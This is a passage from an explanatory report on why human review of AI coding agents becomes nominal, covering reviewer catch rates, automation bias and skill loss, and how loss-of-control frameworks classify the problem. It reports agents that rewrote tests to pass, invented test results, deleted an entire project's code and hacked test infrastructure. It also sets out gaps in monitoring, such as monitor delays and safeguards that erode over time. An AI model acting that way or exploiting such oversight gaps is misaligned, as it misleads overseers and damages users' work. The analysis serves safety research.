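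Out of 10,000 requests, 20 would be dangerous. This reviewer would stop about nine of them, along with 157 safe ones. If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss and a missed dangerous action as 50, the total loss is about 720 units, compared with 1,000 for approving everything. A stricter reviewer who set the threshold halfway between the two averages would catch 84% of the dangerous actions but also stop almost 1,600 safe ones. On these assumptions, the total loss would be about 1,740 units, which is more than with no review.

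The table shows what happens if only the share of dangerous actions changes:

| Dangerous actions | Best catch rate | Best false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 50 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 500 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 10% | 0.05% |

In this calculation, the catch rate falls when unsafe requests are rare, even though no reviewer is tired, bored or careless. When nearly all requests are safe, any given request is less likely to be worth stopping.

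The result depends heavily on who bears the consequences of each error. Every false alarm interrupts the developer, while much of the harm from a miss may fall on colleagues or customers. If the developer behaves as though a miss were only 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the best catch rate for them is 17%.

Better information lets a reviewer catch more dangerous actions while stopping fewer safe ones, which a stricter attitude can't do. If clearer prompts raised *d*′ from 2 to 3, the cost-minimising reviewer in the original example would catch 77% of dangerous actions and stop only 1.2% of safe ones.

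Reviewers learn roughly from experience how often a refusal turns out to be justified, which may lead them to a similar threshold without knowing these probabilities or solving equations. The numbers above illustrate the mechanism. Finding out what a particular reviewer catches requires tests with planted dangerous actions.

#### Boredom as a rival explanation

Recent work suggests that people may miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander, rather than because of a shift in the threshold. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed results from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else.

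As expected, people searching for letters missed more targets when targets were rare. In most of the analyses, however, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. This is probably because long runs of displays with no target are dull, and people miss targets when their thoughts drift. The experiment relied on people's own reports of mind wandering and could not control whose mind wandered, so something else might have caused both the drifting and the misses. Searching for letters is also much simpler than judging an agent's command.

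When their minds were wandering, participants took longer to report that no target was present. A slow approval therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer read carefully, and a rule that flags only very quick approvals would miss reviewers who stare at the prompt while thinking about something else.

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate together can distinguish the two explanations. If a reviewer has raised their threshold, both rates fall and *d*′ stays the same. If their attention has lapsed, the catch rate falls without a matching drop in false alarms, so *d*′ falls. In the example above, if the catch rate dropped from 44% to 20% while false alarms stayed at 1.6%, *d*′ would fall from 2 to about 1.3. Changing the reviewer's incentives might move their threshold, but it would do little to fix lapses of attention caused by boredom.

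### Trusting the agent's judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals even when they are wrong. It can lead a person to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system raised no warning (an error of omission). A related problem, complacency, is checking an automated system less than it needs.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. Complacency appeared when people's other tasks competed with the automated one for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either. This is discouraging for someone setting up oversight, because telling reviewers to be careful is the easiest remedy.

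A developer who answers an agent's approval prompts while writing an e-mail is in the situation that produces complacency. The prompts may also encourage automation bias, because each one presents a single proposed action, often with a reason, before the person has thought about what they would do. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring.

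Complacency should fade when reviewing is a person's only task, so one test is to compare how well they check with and without other work. The test for automation bias is to compare a reviewer's judgement of the same action with and without the agent's explanation. If they spot the danger only when the explanation is missing, the explanation is causing them to miss it. Neither comparison can be made from ordinary logs, so both require a deliberate trial.

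#### Four shortcuts that developers take

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, and the interviews show how developers rely on agents in practice. Most of the developers used agents every day, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The researchers identified four shortcuts that the developers used when reviewing finished work.

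Some reviewers treat an agent's plan as a record of its work. Five developers judged an agent's output largely by the plan it had written beforehand. One of them read the plan, raised objections if necessary, and did not care what the agent did between the plan and the output. This saves a lot of reading, but it works only if the agent follows the plan. In 76 of the reports in the filesystem study, the model had pursued the wrong goal, and in 50 it had gone beyond the scope of the task. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code.

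**Some reviewers treat passed tests as proof that the code is correct.** Several developers read test results instead of code because it was quicker. One thought that with good enough tests, people could treat the code as a "complete black box". Some developers stressed that this depends on the quality of the tests. It also depends on who controls them. In the filesystem study, some agents changed the tests to make them pass instead of fixing the program, and one made up test results.

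Developers skimmed outputs, summaries and explanations and assumed that anything serious would stand out. One looked through the names and inputs of the functions in a change and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. Another had the agent diagram how data moved through a large change. Skimming can reveal a missing component but is unlikely to catch one wrong character in a deletion command.

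**Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory.** The researchers themselves link this shortcut to automation bias. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed. Agreement is good evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents they studied relied on one of three model families.

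Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce too much to examine. This is fair, given how quickly reviewers run out of time to read. But the shortcuts share a weakness because much of the evidence they rely on comes from the agent. If the agent has misunderstood the task, the same misunderstanding may affect its plan, tests and summary.

Not everyone relied on them. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues' decisions depended on that developer knowing how the code worked. Others were strict with established products but let agents run freely on prototypes. With 17 interviews, mostly from one company, the study can show that these habits exist among skilled users, but not how common they are or how many errors they let through.

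### Losing track of what the agent is doing

A rested, sceptical and skilled reviewer can still know too little about the current situation to judge a request. Researchers use the term "situation awareness" for knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

Bainbridge describes how plant operators who controlled a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. They built up predictions and decisions that they could use later, rather than a set of readings. An operator who only supervises automatic equipment hasn't built these up, and has to act on minimal information if something goes wrong quickly.

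The same applies to someone who sees the fortieth request of a session without having followed the previous 39. Deleting a folder may be safe only if the agent copied its contents elsewhere twenty steps ago. The earlier fan-out example allowed one minute for recovering this kind of context. Bainbridge's operators needed far longer, although chemical plants are very different from coding sessions.

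Automation can also hide the early signs of a fault. Bainbridge gives the example of a controller that keeps compensating for a problem, so no trend shows up until the process is beyond control. An agent that keeps retrying a failed command in different ways could have a similar effect. The person overseeing it would see steady progress and learn of the underlying problem late, if at all.

Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they felt distant from code they had not written. One spent quite a while working out where to make a very small change, such as a different font size. Another compared reviewing an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting. The distance grows with each round of corrections, because the agent may change several places at once and the developer has to review everything again.

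*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 people who use coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of the code, and 13 about subtle bugs getting past review. The survey recorded these concerns but did not measure how much understanding anyone had lost.

An evaluator can test whether a reviewer has lost track of the agent by interrupting them, hiding the screen, and asking what the agent is working on, what it has changed so far and what it will probably do next. The evaluator then compares the answers with the log. Giving the reviewer a break is a way to tell this problem apart from fading vigilance, because rest restores attention, but a reviewer who leaves while the agent keeps working comes back knowing less about what it has done.

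### Loss of skill

Reviewers who hand over their own work to an agent may gradually lose the ability to judge that work. Bainbridge describes how physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one.

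Knowledge fades as well, because people recall most easily what they use often. They also acquire this kind of knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never have had those skills.

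People usually have to take over from automation when something unusual has happened, which is when the job needs more skill than normal. But automation takes away the easy parts of the work, and with them the practice that prepared people for the hard parts.

Mitchell and colleagues cite a more recent example from medicine, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from about 28% before the AI was introduced to 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so the patients or the workload may have changed too. Still, it measured how well doctors worked unaided, which is necessary to support a claim about lost skill. The evidence on coding agents discussed here includes no comparable measurement.

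Skill loss shows up when a reviewer does the underlying task without AI and performs worse than they did months before. A break won't restore the skill, and a better prompt won't help if the reviewer no longer understands what it describes. The developer who released a feature in Go had a different problem, which was never having learned the language well enough to judge the code. They would do just as poorly on a test without AI, but their performance would not have declined over time.

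Bainbridge argues that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and takes more factors into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. A supervisor can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the organisation brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what the supervisor should base that judgement on. She calls this "an impossible task". Keeping up old skills does not solve the problem when agents are better than their reviewers at the work itself.

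### Does oversight make people worse at overseeing?

Mitchell and colleagues combine many of these causes into one argument, summarised as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use agents must pursue their own goal while supervising the agent. The agent produces more than they can examine, so they approve by habit and rely on shortcuts. As they take less part in the work, they lose track of it and then lose the skills it requires. They end up least prepared for the rare situations that most need someone to step in.

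When companies train AI systems, they often use human approval as a sign that a system did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident summaries and simple, easily skimmed plans. Those outputs would be harder to scrutinise, so the next round of approvals would be even less reliable.

These steps do not have equal support:

| Step in the argument | Evidence from people using agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
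| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers approve by habit | Personal accounts and companies' descriptions | Boredom among people supervising drones |
| They replace scrutiny with shortcuts | Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues | Overreliance on chatbots and decision aids |
| They lose track of the work | The same interviews | Industrial automation, including Bainbridge's paper |
| They lose skill | Personal accounts and concerns | Colonoscopy and an experiment on essay writing |
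| Training on poor approvals makes agents harder to oversee | None | Studies in which people preferred chatbots that agreed with them |

The evidence from agents is strongest for the shortcuts and weakest for the long-term effects. None of these studies followed the same reviewers over months to see whether their oversight got worse. The training loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe as potential remains a hypothesis.

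Another problem with the slogan is that delegation, not oversight, may cause the loss of skill. A doctor who finds fewer growths without AI, or a developer who forgets how to write a certain kind of code, may have lost the skill because they stopped doing the work themselves. If so, reviewers could keep the skill by regularly doing some of the work by hand, and could go on overseeing agents. If oversight itself is the cause, the organisation would have to limit how much of it each person does.

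One objection Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. The tasks do differ, but neither side has the long-term data to show whether people will adapt.

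Another objection is that better tools and clearer explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but argue that explanations rely on the same mental abilities that wear down with use and can increase unjustified trust. Their argument is convincing for tired or complacent reviewers. It is less convincing when the prompt omits what an action will do, because better information directly helps the reviewer tell actions apart.

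A third objection is that people will have less need to supervise agents as the agents get better at doing what their users want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown that agents will become that reliable. The signal detection example also suggests that reviewers will catch a smaller share of dangerous actions as those actions become rarer. If better agents made dangerous actions ten times rarer, from one in 500 to one in 5,000, the best catch rate would drop from 44% to 10%. People would still be safer, because about two dangerous actions would get through in every 10,000 requests instead of 11, but almost all of that safety would come from the agent rather than the reviewer.

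## Classifying the failure as loss of control

When an organisation finds that its reviewers stop almost nothing, it has to decide what kind of risk to record. Many risk frameworks have a category called loss of control, and putting nominal oversight in that category affects which team handles the problem, what that team measures and how urgent the problem seems. But definitions of loss of control differ so much that the same unread permission prompts can count as an example of it, a step towards it, or neither.

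### Three definitions compared

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of AI risks by experts from many countries, changed the definition of loss of control used in its 2025 edition. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote the 2025 definition in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, alongside the definition in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a set of commitments that AI companies can sign.

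| Source | What has to happen | Does nominal oversight count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | It is a step towards loss of control, and becomes loss of control if people can't go back to real oversight |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible" | Not in itself, though it can make loss of control easier |
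| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | People lose the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Yes if reviewers can't intervene in time, but doubtful if they could and don't look |

Both editions of the report concern AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. A developer who approves every prompt without reading it can still press Escape to stop the agent. Colleagues can withdraw the agent's access, and the company behind the model can switch it off. If this developer lets an agent delete shared branches, the deletion causes damage but is not a loss of control in the report's sense.

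The 2025 edition still covered the problem, because it distinguished active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people delegate decisions that they can no longer meaningfully oversee, which can happen without any resistance from the AI. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* how competitive pressure and strong trust lead people to hand over decisions, which then become too complex or opaque to supervise. The 2025 edition also mentioned decisions that are too fast to oversee, and people who stop checking because nobody requires them to.

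That nearly describes nominal oversight, but the definition also requires that there be no clear way to regain control. A developer who approves by habit could start reading prompts tomorrow. A company that relies on agents for most of its code would find it harder to resume checking their work. In the earlier example, reviewing the code that one developer produced with agents took 25 to 50 hours a week. A company with 200 such developers would need 125 to 250 full-time reviewers, or would have to produce much less code. If its competitors carried on as before, it might have no realistic way to regain control.

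The *International AI Safety Report 2026* now mentions passive loss of control only in a footnote. According to the footnote, the section on loss of control deals with active scenarios, while a section on human autonomy partly covers similar scenarios, including over-reliance on AI. The section on reliability discusses agents whose failures cause harm before anyone can intervene. The report therefore covers most of what makes oversight nominal, but under headings other than loss of control.

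According to the 2026 edition, loss of control would require an AI system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. Nominal oversight affects the environment, because an agent whose overseers approve every request has, in practice, very broad permissions. Some experts consider catastrophe implausible because they expect monitoring to identify and prevent dangerous behaviour, but nominal monitoring does not do this.

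The EU Code's definition of loss of control doesn't require that regaining control be difficult. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) say that the definitions in the Code and the 2025 report have the broadest consensus behind them, but find that they differ on this point. This is a little surprising, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired both the report and one of the working groups behind the Code.

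If an AI agent, rather than a conventional program, had sent the orders in the Knight Capital failure, the case would fit the Code's definition, because staff could not reliably direct the system or shut it down for about 45 minutes. It would not fit the definition in either edition of the report, because there was a clear and fairly inexpensive way to regain control, which was to disconnect the servers. The $460 million was the cost of the damage in the meantime, not of regaining control.

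The Code is harder to apply to a person who has a working stop button but never looks at the screen. On a literal reading, this person still has the ability to shut the model down. One could argue, though, that nobody can *reliably* direct a system they aren't watching. The Code's list of possible causes supports the literal reading, since causes such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking all concern the model. But the list includes only causes from which the risk "may" emerge, so it doesn't rule out human inattention.

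MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* shows that the code's second draft listed "loss of human oversight" among the risks that companies had to address. That name fits nominal oversight better than the one in the final text. The change doesn't prove that the drafters wanted to exclude inattentive reviewers, but it weakens the case for including them under the final text.

### Grading loss of control by its consequences

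Definitions that ask only whether control is lost treat a deleted folder and the end of humanity as the same kind of event, or else ignore the folder. Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose degrees instead. They took 12 concrete scenarios from the literature and placed them on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. From the graph they derived three categories:

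- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control covers events that cause great damage and are difficult, but still possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control covers events that are as severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction.

The paper separates Deviation from Bounded loss of control using the economic threshold by which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies identify national-level events. The deleted branches would be a Deviation, as would most of the harm that coding agents have done to their users' files. This classification is a useful check on safety teams that are tempted to describe such incidents as the beginning of a catastrophe.

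Knight Capital is harder to classify. The damage was great, but someone only had to disconnect the system to contain it, so the case matches Bounded loss of control on severity and Deviation on ease of containment. The graph may not classify such cases well because Stix and colleagues used economic impact to measure both severity and persistence. A single measure can't easily distinguish an expensive failure that ends within the hour from one that continues for years. They describe the graph's scales as arbitrary and its boundaries as inexact.

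A bigger limitation for judging oversight is that the scheme grades events rather than oversight arrangements. If two companies use the same agent and neither has had an accident, the scheme can't distinguish between them, even if one company's reviewers would catch 90% of dangerous actions and the other's would catch none. Stix and colleagues also leave out human disempowerment, the gradual loss of people's influence over decisions, because it is too uncertain for their method. Passive loss of control therefore has no clear position on the graph.

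Nominal oversight fits better into another part of the paper, which describes a "state of vulnerability". In this state, AI systems have enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger might be misalignment, meaning that the AI pursues something people did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. Nominal oversight would help create this state because the reviewer no longer limits what the agent can do. On this account, it is a step towards loss of control even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

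#### Warning levels

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. Their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, distinguishes indicators, which are behaviours that could signal a loss of control, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The evidence for them determines one of five warning levels, above a baseline of normal operation:

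| Level | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm |
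| 5 | Failure of the basic control mechanisms, corrections that don't work, and large-scale harm that is hard to contain |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found documented cases in both real use and experiments, which rules out levels 0 and 1 by their criteria.

All seven indicators concern the AI system, so the warning level would not rise if a company's agents behaved perfectly while nobody read a permission prompt for a year. The company would learn that its reviewers were ineffective only after an agent misbehaved, and perhaps not even then, because an incident counts only if someone notices it. The false police tip, for example, went undiscovered for 72 days. Poor oversight could therefore keep the warning level low by reducing the number of incidents that people detect.

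This result is strange because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues start from a definition that includes people. It refers to an operator who can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. They also expect loss of control to develop gradually. An eighth indicator, such as a falling catch rate among reviewers, would fit both the definition and the expectation.

### Control as a loop that can fail

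Safety engineers in industries such as aviation use an approach to control called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which considers people and machines together. In STAMP, a system is safe as long as it stays within limits called safety constraints. A controller keeps it there by taking control actions and using feedback to see their effect. Barrett and colleagues apply this to AI and conclude that when a system with such controls moves outside its constraints, control has been lost. This can happen without any component breaking, and an AI can contribute to the failure while working exactly as its developers trained it to.

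Per-action approval is a simple loop of this kind. The reviewer is the controller, the agent is the controlled process, a refusal is a control action, and the permission prompt is feedback. The reviewer also needs a process model, which is their idea of what the agent is doing. The loop can fail because the prompt leaves out important facts, because the reviewer's process model is out of date, or because a refusal doesn't change what the agent ends up doing. Several causes of poor review described earlier are therefore faults in particular parts of this loop, and each part can be checked separately.

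STPA, the analysis method based on STAMP, has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Next, they ask how each control action could be unsafe, for instance if someone takes it too late or not at all. Finally, they work out how each unsafe case could arise.

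Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used STPA to examine how an AI company might use a coding agent on its own software. They define control as lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes within the time needed to prevent serious harm. This definition relies on the same comparison made earlier, between a person's response time and the time until an action becomes irreversible.

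One of their unsafe control actions is a stop command that arrives after the agent has produced something harmful. They describe two ways this could happen. In a procedural delay, the people responsible know that they should stop the agent, but the organisation takes too long to decide. In a feedback delay, the warning is late, stuck in a queue or lost on the way. Knight Capital had both problems, because nobody had told staff when to disconnect a system and the warning e-mails went unread.

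Under this definition, nominal oversight can itself be a loss of control, provided the harm at stake is serious, even if control would be easy to regain and the agent is not misaligned. Barrett and colleagues define loss of control slightly differently, requiring the system to leave its safety constraints. An agent that happens to stay within them would still be under control, although they recognise that a control system can degrade gradually before it fails.

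#### How working safeguards weaken together

A loop can also deteriorate while everyone does their job reasonably well. Carlucci and colleagues studied this with another technique, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how ordinary variations in different parts of an organisation can add up to a serious problem.

They describe a pattern in which several safeguards gradually weaken over some months. Exceptions to the permission rules accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the review requirements stay the same while the number of code changes grows. Each decision is sensible by itself, but all of them respond to the same pressure to get more done with fewer interruptions.

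Suppose a human reviewer and a software monitor each catch 90% of dangerous changes, and their misses are unrelated. Then 1% of dangerous changes get past both. If both catch rates fall to 60%, that share rises to 16%. If the reviewer and the monitor also come to miss the same changes, it rises to 40%, the same as with only one of them.

To decide whether to accept a change, the human reviewer has to weigh the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the company's rules and the monitor's risk score. But monitoring often happens after the agent has finished its session, so the score may arrive when the change is already part of the product. Public documents mention a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, in which an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions.

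A new model can weaken the safeguards immediately, because the company adjusted its monitoring to the old one. Agent-written code can weaken them more slowly, because as agents write more of the tests and documentation, reviewers increasingly judge the agents' work against standards that agents produced.

Carlucci and colleagues also looked for gaps in assigned responsibilities. Companies' published safety frameworks name someone who can temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it, though such a person may well exist inside the companies. The analysis relies on public documents and a generic company, and the researchers used a language model to suggest some of the failure scenarios, so it is best treated as a list of things to check. It doesn't show that any of these failures is happening or how likely they are.

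### What the measurements include

Researchers and policymakers assess loss of control mainly by testing how models behave, counting incidents and asking experts. As currently used, these methods provide little information about the human reviewer.

Most of the tests are benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks published from 2023 to 2026 and sorts the dangers they cover into ten categories. One category is autonomy and control risks. The paper describes loss of human oversight as the most immediate form of these risks, meaning that agents are so opaque to their supervisors that meaningful monitoring becomes impractical.

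Li and colleagues also compared how the benchmarks work on six points: where the pressure to misbehave comes from, how realistic the environment is, what the agent can do, how the scoring works, how finely each benchmark divides the agent's behaviour, and whether it considers usefulness as well as safety. None of the six involves a human reviewer. The closest concern in the ten categories is that agents may take irreversible actions without asking for confirmation. A test for this can show whether the agent asks, but how the person answers matters just as much.

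Benchmarks can measure how often an agent requests dangerous actions, but not how many of those requests a reviewer stops. In the earlier signal detection example, the reviewer let through about 11 of 20 dangerous actions. A reviewer who never looked would let through all 20, but the agent's benchmark score would be the same.

The scores are uncertain evidence, even about agents. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked them consistently. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmarks covered direct misuse, malicious instructions hidden in data, and misaligned goals, but none came from the category that includes loss of oversight.

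Uuk and colleagues instead assessed how good the evidence for loss of control is. They selected 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of them independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

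Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the strength of the evidence rather than the probability. Six of the eight properties received the same rating. The evidence on autonomous replication was contradictory, and the evidence on situational awareness, which includes recognising a test, leaned slightly against it. No study scored well on whether its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues suggest this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic experiment would be irresponsible. The models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review is also a poor guide to what current models can do.

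The review explicitly excludes both passive loss of control and delegated control, in which an AI acts on what it believes people would approve of without waiting for commands. Its "weakly plausible" judgment therefore applies to AI systems that seek power and resist correction, and isn't evidence that the risk of nominal oversight is small or large.

Expert judgement affects the other methods too, since experts decide which scenarios to plot on a graph and which incidents count towards a warning level. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, opinions on the likelihood of loss of control vary greatly. Those opinions concern future scenarios in which AI systems escape everyone's control, so an organisation can't use them to judge whether its own reviewers are effective today.

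The measures that come closest to the reviewer are still proposals. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies keep track of:

- the time from an alert to an intervention
- the number of agent-written changes compared with what reviewers can handle
- the quality of a sample of reviews
- the share of agent activity that monitoring covers
- the number and age of exceptions to permission rules

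Of these figures, only the quality of sampled reviews could reveal a careless reviewer who has plenty of time. The others can reveal an overloaded team or rules that have become too loose. Because some of the figures could help an attacker, the researchers suggest publishing only summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence. They note that regulation does not generally require companies to disclose such figures.

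### How broad the category should be

People who prefer a narrow definition of loss of control worry that widespread use will weaken the term. In August 2026, the law firm Trowers & Hamlins described incidents during AI companies' tests that summer as "losing control of an AI system". In one of them, OpenAI's models hacked the infrastructure around a test of their hacking skills. This is a natural use of the phrase, but the companies recovered from these incidents. Stix and colleagues warn that applying the term to lesser failures could amount to "crying wolf" and lead policymakers to doubt the extreme cases as well.

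Planning for emergencies is another reason to keep the definition narrow. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts the wording of the 2026 report because he is planning for catastrophes, which might require governments to shut down data centres or power grids. A developer approving a bad command should not trigger that kind of response.

Supporters of a broad definition reply that a narrow one leads organisations to recognise the problem too late. If control counts as lost only when regaining it is extremely difficult, an organisation has no reason to use the category while it can still regain control easily. Carlucci and colleagues point out that most frameworks focus on misaligned models, and that tests of a model can't detect monitoring gaps or the erosion of review in the organisation around it.

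*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines loss of control very broadly, saying that a person or organisation loses control when its systems are no longer on track to achieve its goals reliably. Low-level failures may stay at that level or spread upwards. A delivery company can cope with one driver who can't operate a truck, but if an earthquake stops most of its drivers, the company has lost control of its deliveries. Similarly, one inattentive reviewer may make little difference to a bank, but a thousand could leave it unable to say what its agents are doing.

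A broad definition may still not cover nominal oversight. If an agent reliably does what the organisation wants, the organisation is still achieving its goals, so by this standard it remains in control even though nobody checks anything. That standard may be acceptable for unimportant work, but for dangerous work it overlooks the reviewer's purpose, which is to protect people when the agent stops being reliable.

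The two camps are closer than their definitions suggest. Gruetzemacher accepts that catastrophic loss of control can be accidental, for example when groups of agents interact too fast for people to oversee them or when society becomes too dependent on AI to switch it off. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for such cases, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, because the failure should end once something interrupts the interaction. But his circuit breakers for the mildest class of accident include human checkpoints as well as automatic kill switches. A checkpoint where the reviewer approves everything wouldn't interrupt anything, so even people planning only for catastrophe have to establish whether their reviewers are effective.

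The argument for a narrow definition is convincing for emergency powers and public warnings, where a false alarm can do serious harm. Within an organisation, waiting to record a failure until control is extremely difficult to regain would defeat the purpose of a risk register. A better entry would record whether reviewers can stop a dangerous action in time and, separately, how severe and lasting the worst plausible harm would be. If one reviewer approves every command in a disposable test environment and another approves every payment at a bank, their oversight is equally nominal, but only the bank needs to treat the problem as urgent.

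## Classifying the failure as a human-computer interaction hazard

A risk register can also classify nominal oversight as a human-computer interaction hazard, meaning a source of harm in how people use, trust or depend on AI systems. Most definitions of loss of control concern what an AI system does or whether people can still stop it. Interaction categories describe the people, so they can cover a reviewer who has a working stop button but never looks at the screen. However, these categories can make bad design look like a personal failing. A company that records "overreliance by the user" might send its developers on a training course when the problem is that the prompts don't show what a command will do.

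### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The best-known general catalogue of AI risks is the MIT AI Risk Repository. Slattery and colleagues compiled it from 74 existing frameworks, which between them list 1,725 risks, and sorted most of these into seven domains with 24 subdomains. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce the definitions. One of the seven domains is human-computer interaction, and it has two parts:

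- **Overreliance and unsafe use** covers people who trust or depend on AI systems in ways that harm them. It includes emotional dependence on a chatbot as well as inappropriate use of AI in a critical situation, such as a medical emergency.
- **Loss of human agency and autonomy** covers people who delegate key decisions to AI systems, and systems whose decisions reduce human control. People may end up feeling disempowered or losing mental abilities.

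A developer who approves prompts by habit fits the first part. A company where nobody really decides what the agents do any more fits the second, which is close to passive loss of control. Neither definition mentions reviewers, approvals or the volume of actions. Among the 24 definitions, the word "oversight" appears only under governance failure, which concerns regulation and oversight mechanisms that fall behind AI development. Someone who searches the catalogue for "oversight" could easily misfile a reviewer's failure to read prompts as a governance failure.

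A separate domain covers the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, including AI that acts against its users' goals and AI that lacks the capability or robustness to work reliably. Nominal oversight usually does damage only when one of these problems leads an agent to request something dangerous. Slattery and colleagues placed each risk in the single most relevant category, while accepting that the categories overlap. That is sensible for a catalogue, but an incident in which an agent made a mistake and a person approved it belongs in two categories.

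The repository also codes each risk by cause, intent and timing, with an "other" option in each category for unclear cases. The cause is a decision or action by either a human or an AI system. Intent depends on whether the risk is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and timing on whether it arises before or after deployment. Habitual approval is clearly unintentional and happens after deployment, but its cause is harder to code because the harm requires both the agent's request and the person's approval.

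### Categories written for AI agents

#### Misplaced trust and overwhelmed reviewers

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes widely used lists of security risks, including a top ten for AI agents. The ninth entry is human-agent trust exploitation. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) describes this as misleading people into approving harmful actions through confident, polished explanations.

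This fits automation bias well, since the reviewer considers the request and comes to the wrong conclusion, but it fits habituation badly, because an explanation can't mislead someone who doesn't read it. The evidence behind the category is also hard to judge, because Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real incident or attack for six of the ten entries but not for this one.

An older OWASP list of threats has a closer match. *Agentic AI* (2025), an updated version of that list, includes a threat called "overwhelming the human in the loop", which concerns the limits of what a reviewer can take in. An attacker can deliberately create a high volume of requests to wear reviewers down, but ordinarily the cause is a well-behaved agent that sends too many requests. A company that looks for this threat only in its security logs will miss these ordinary cases.

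#### Oversight saturation

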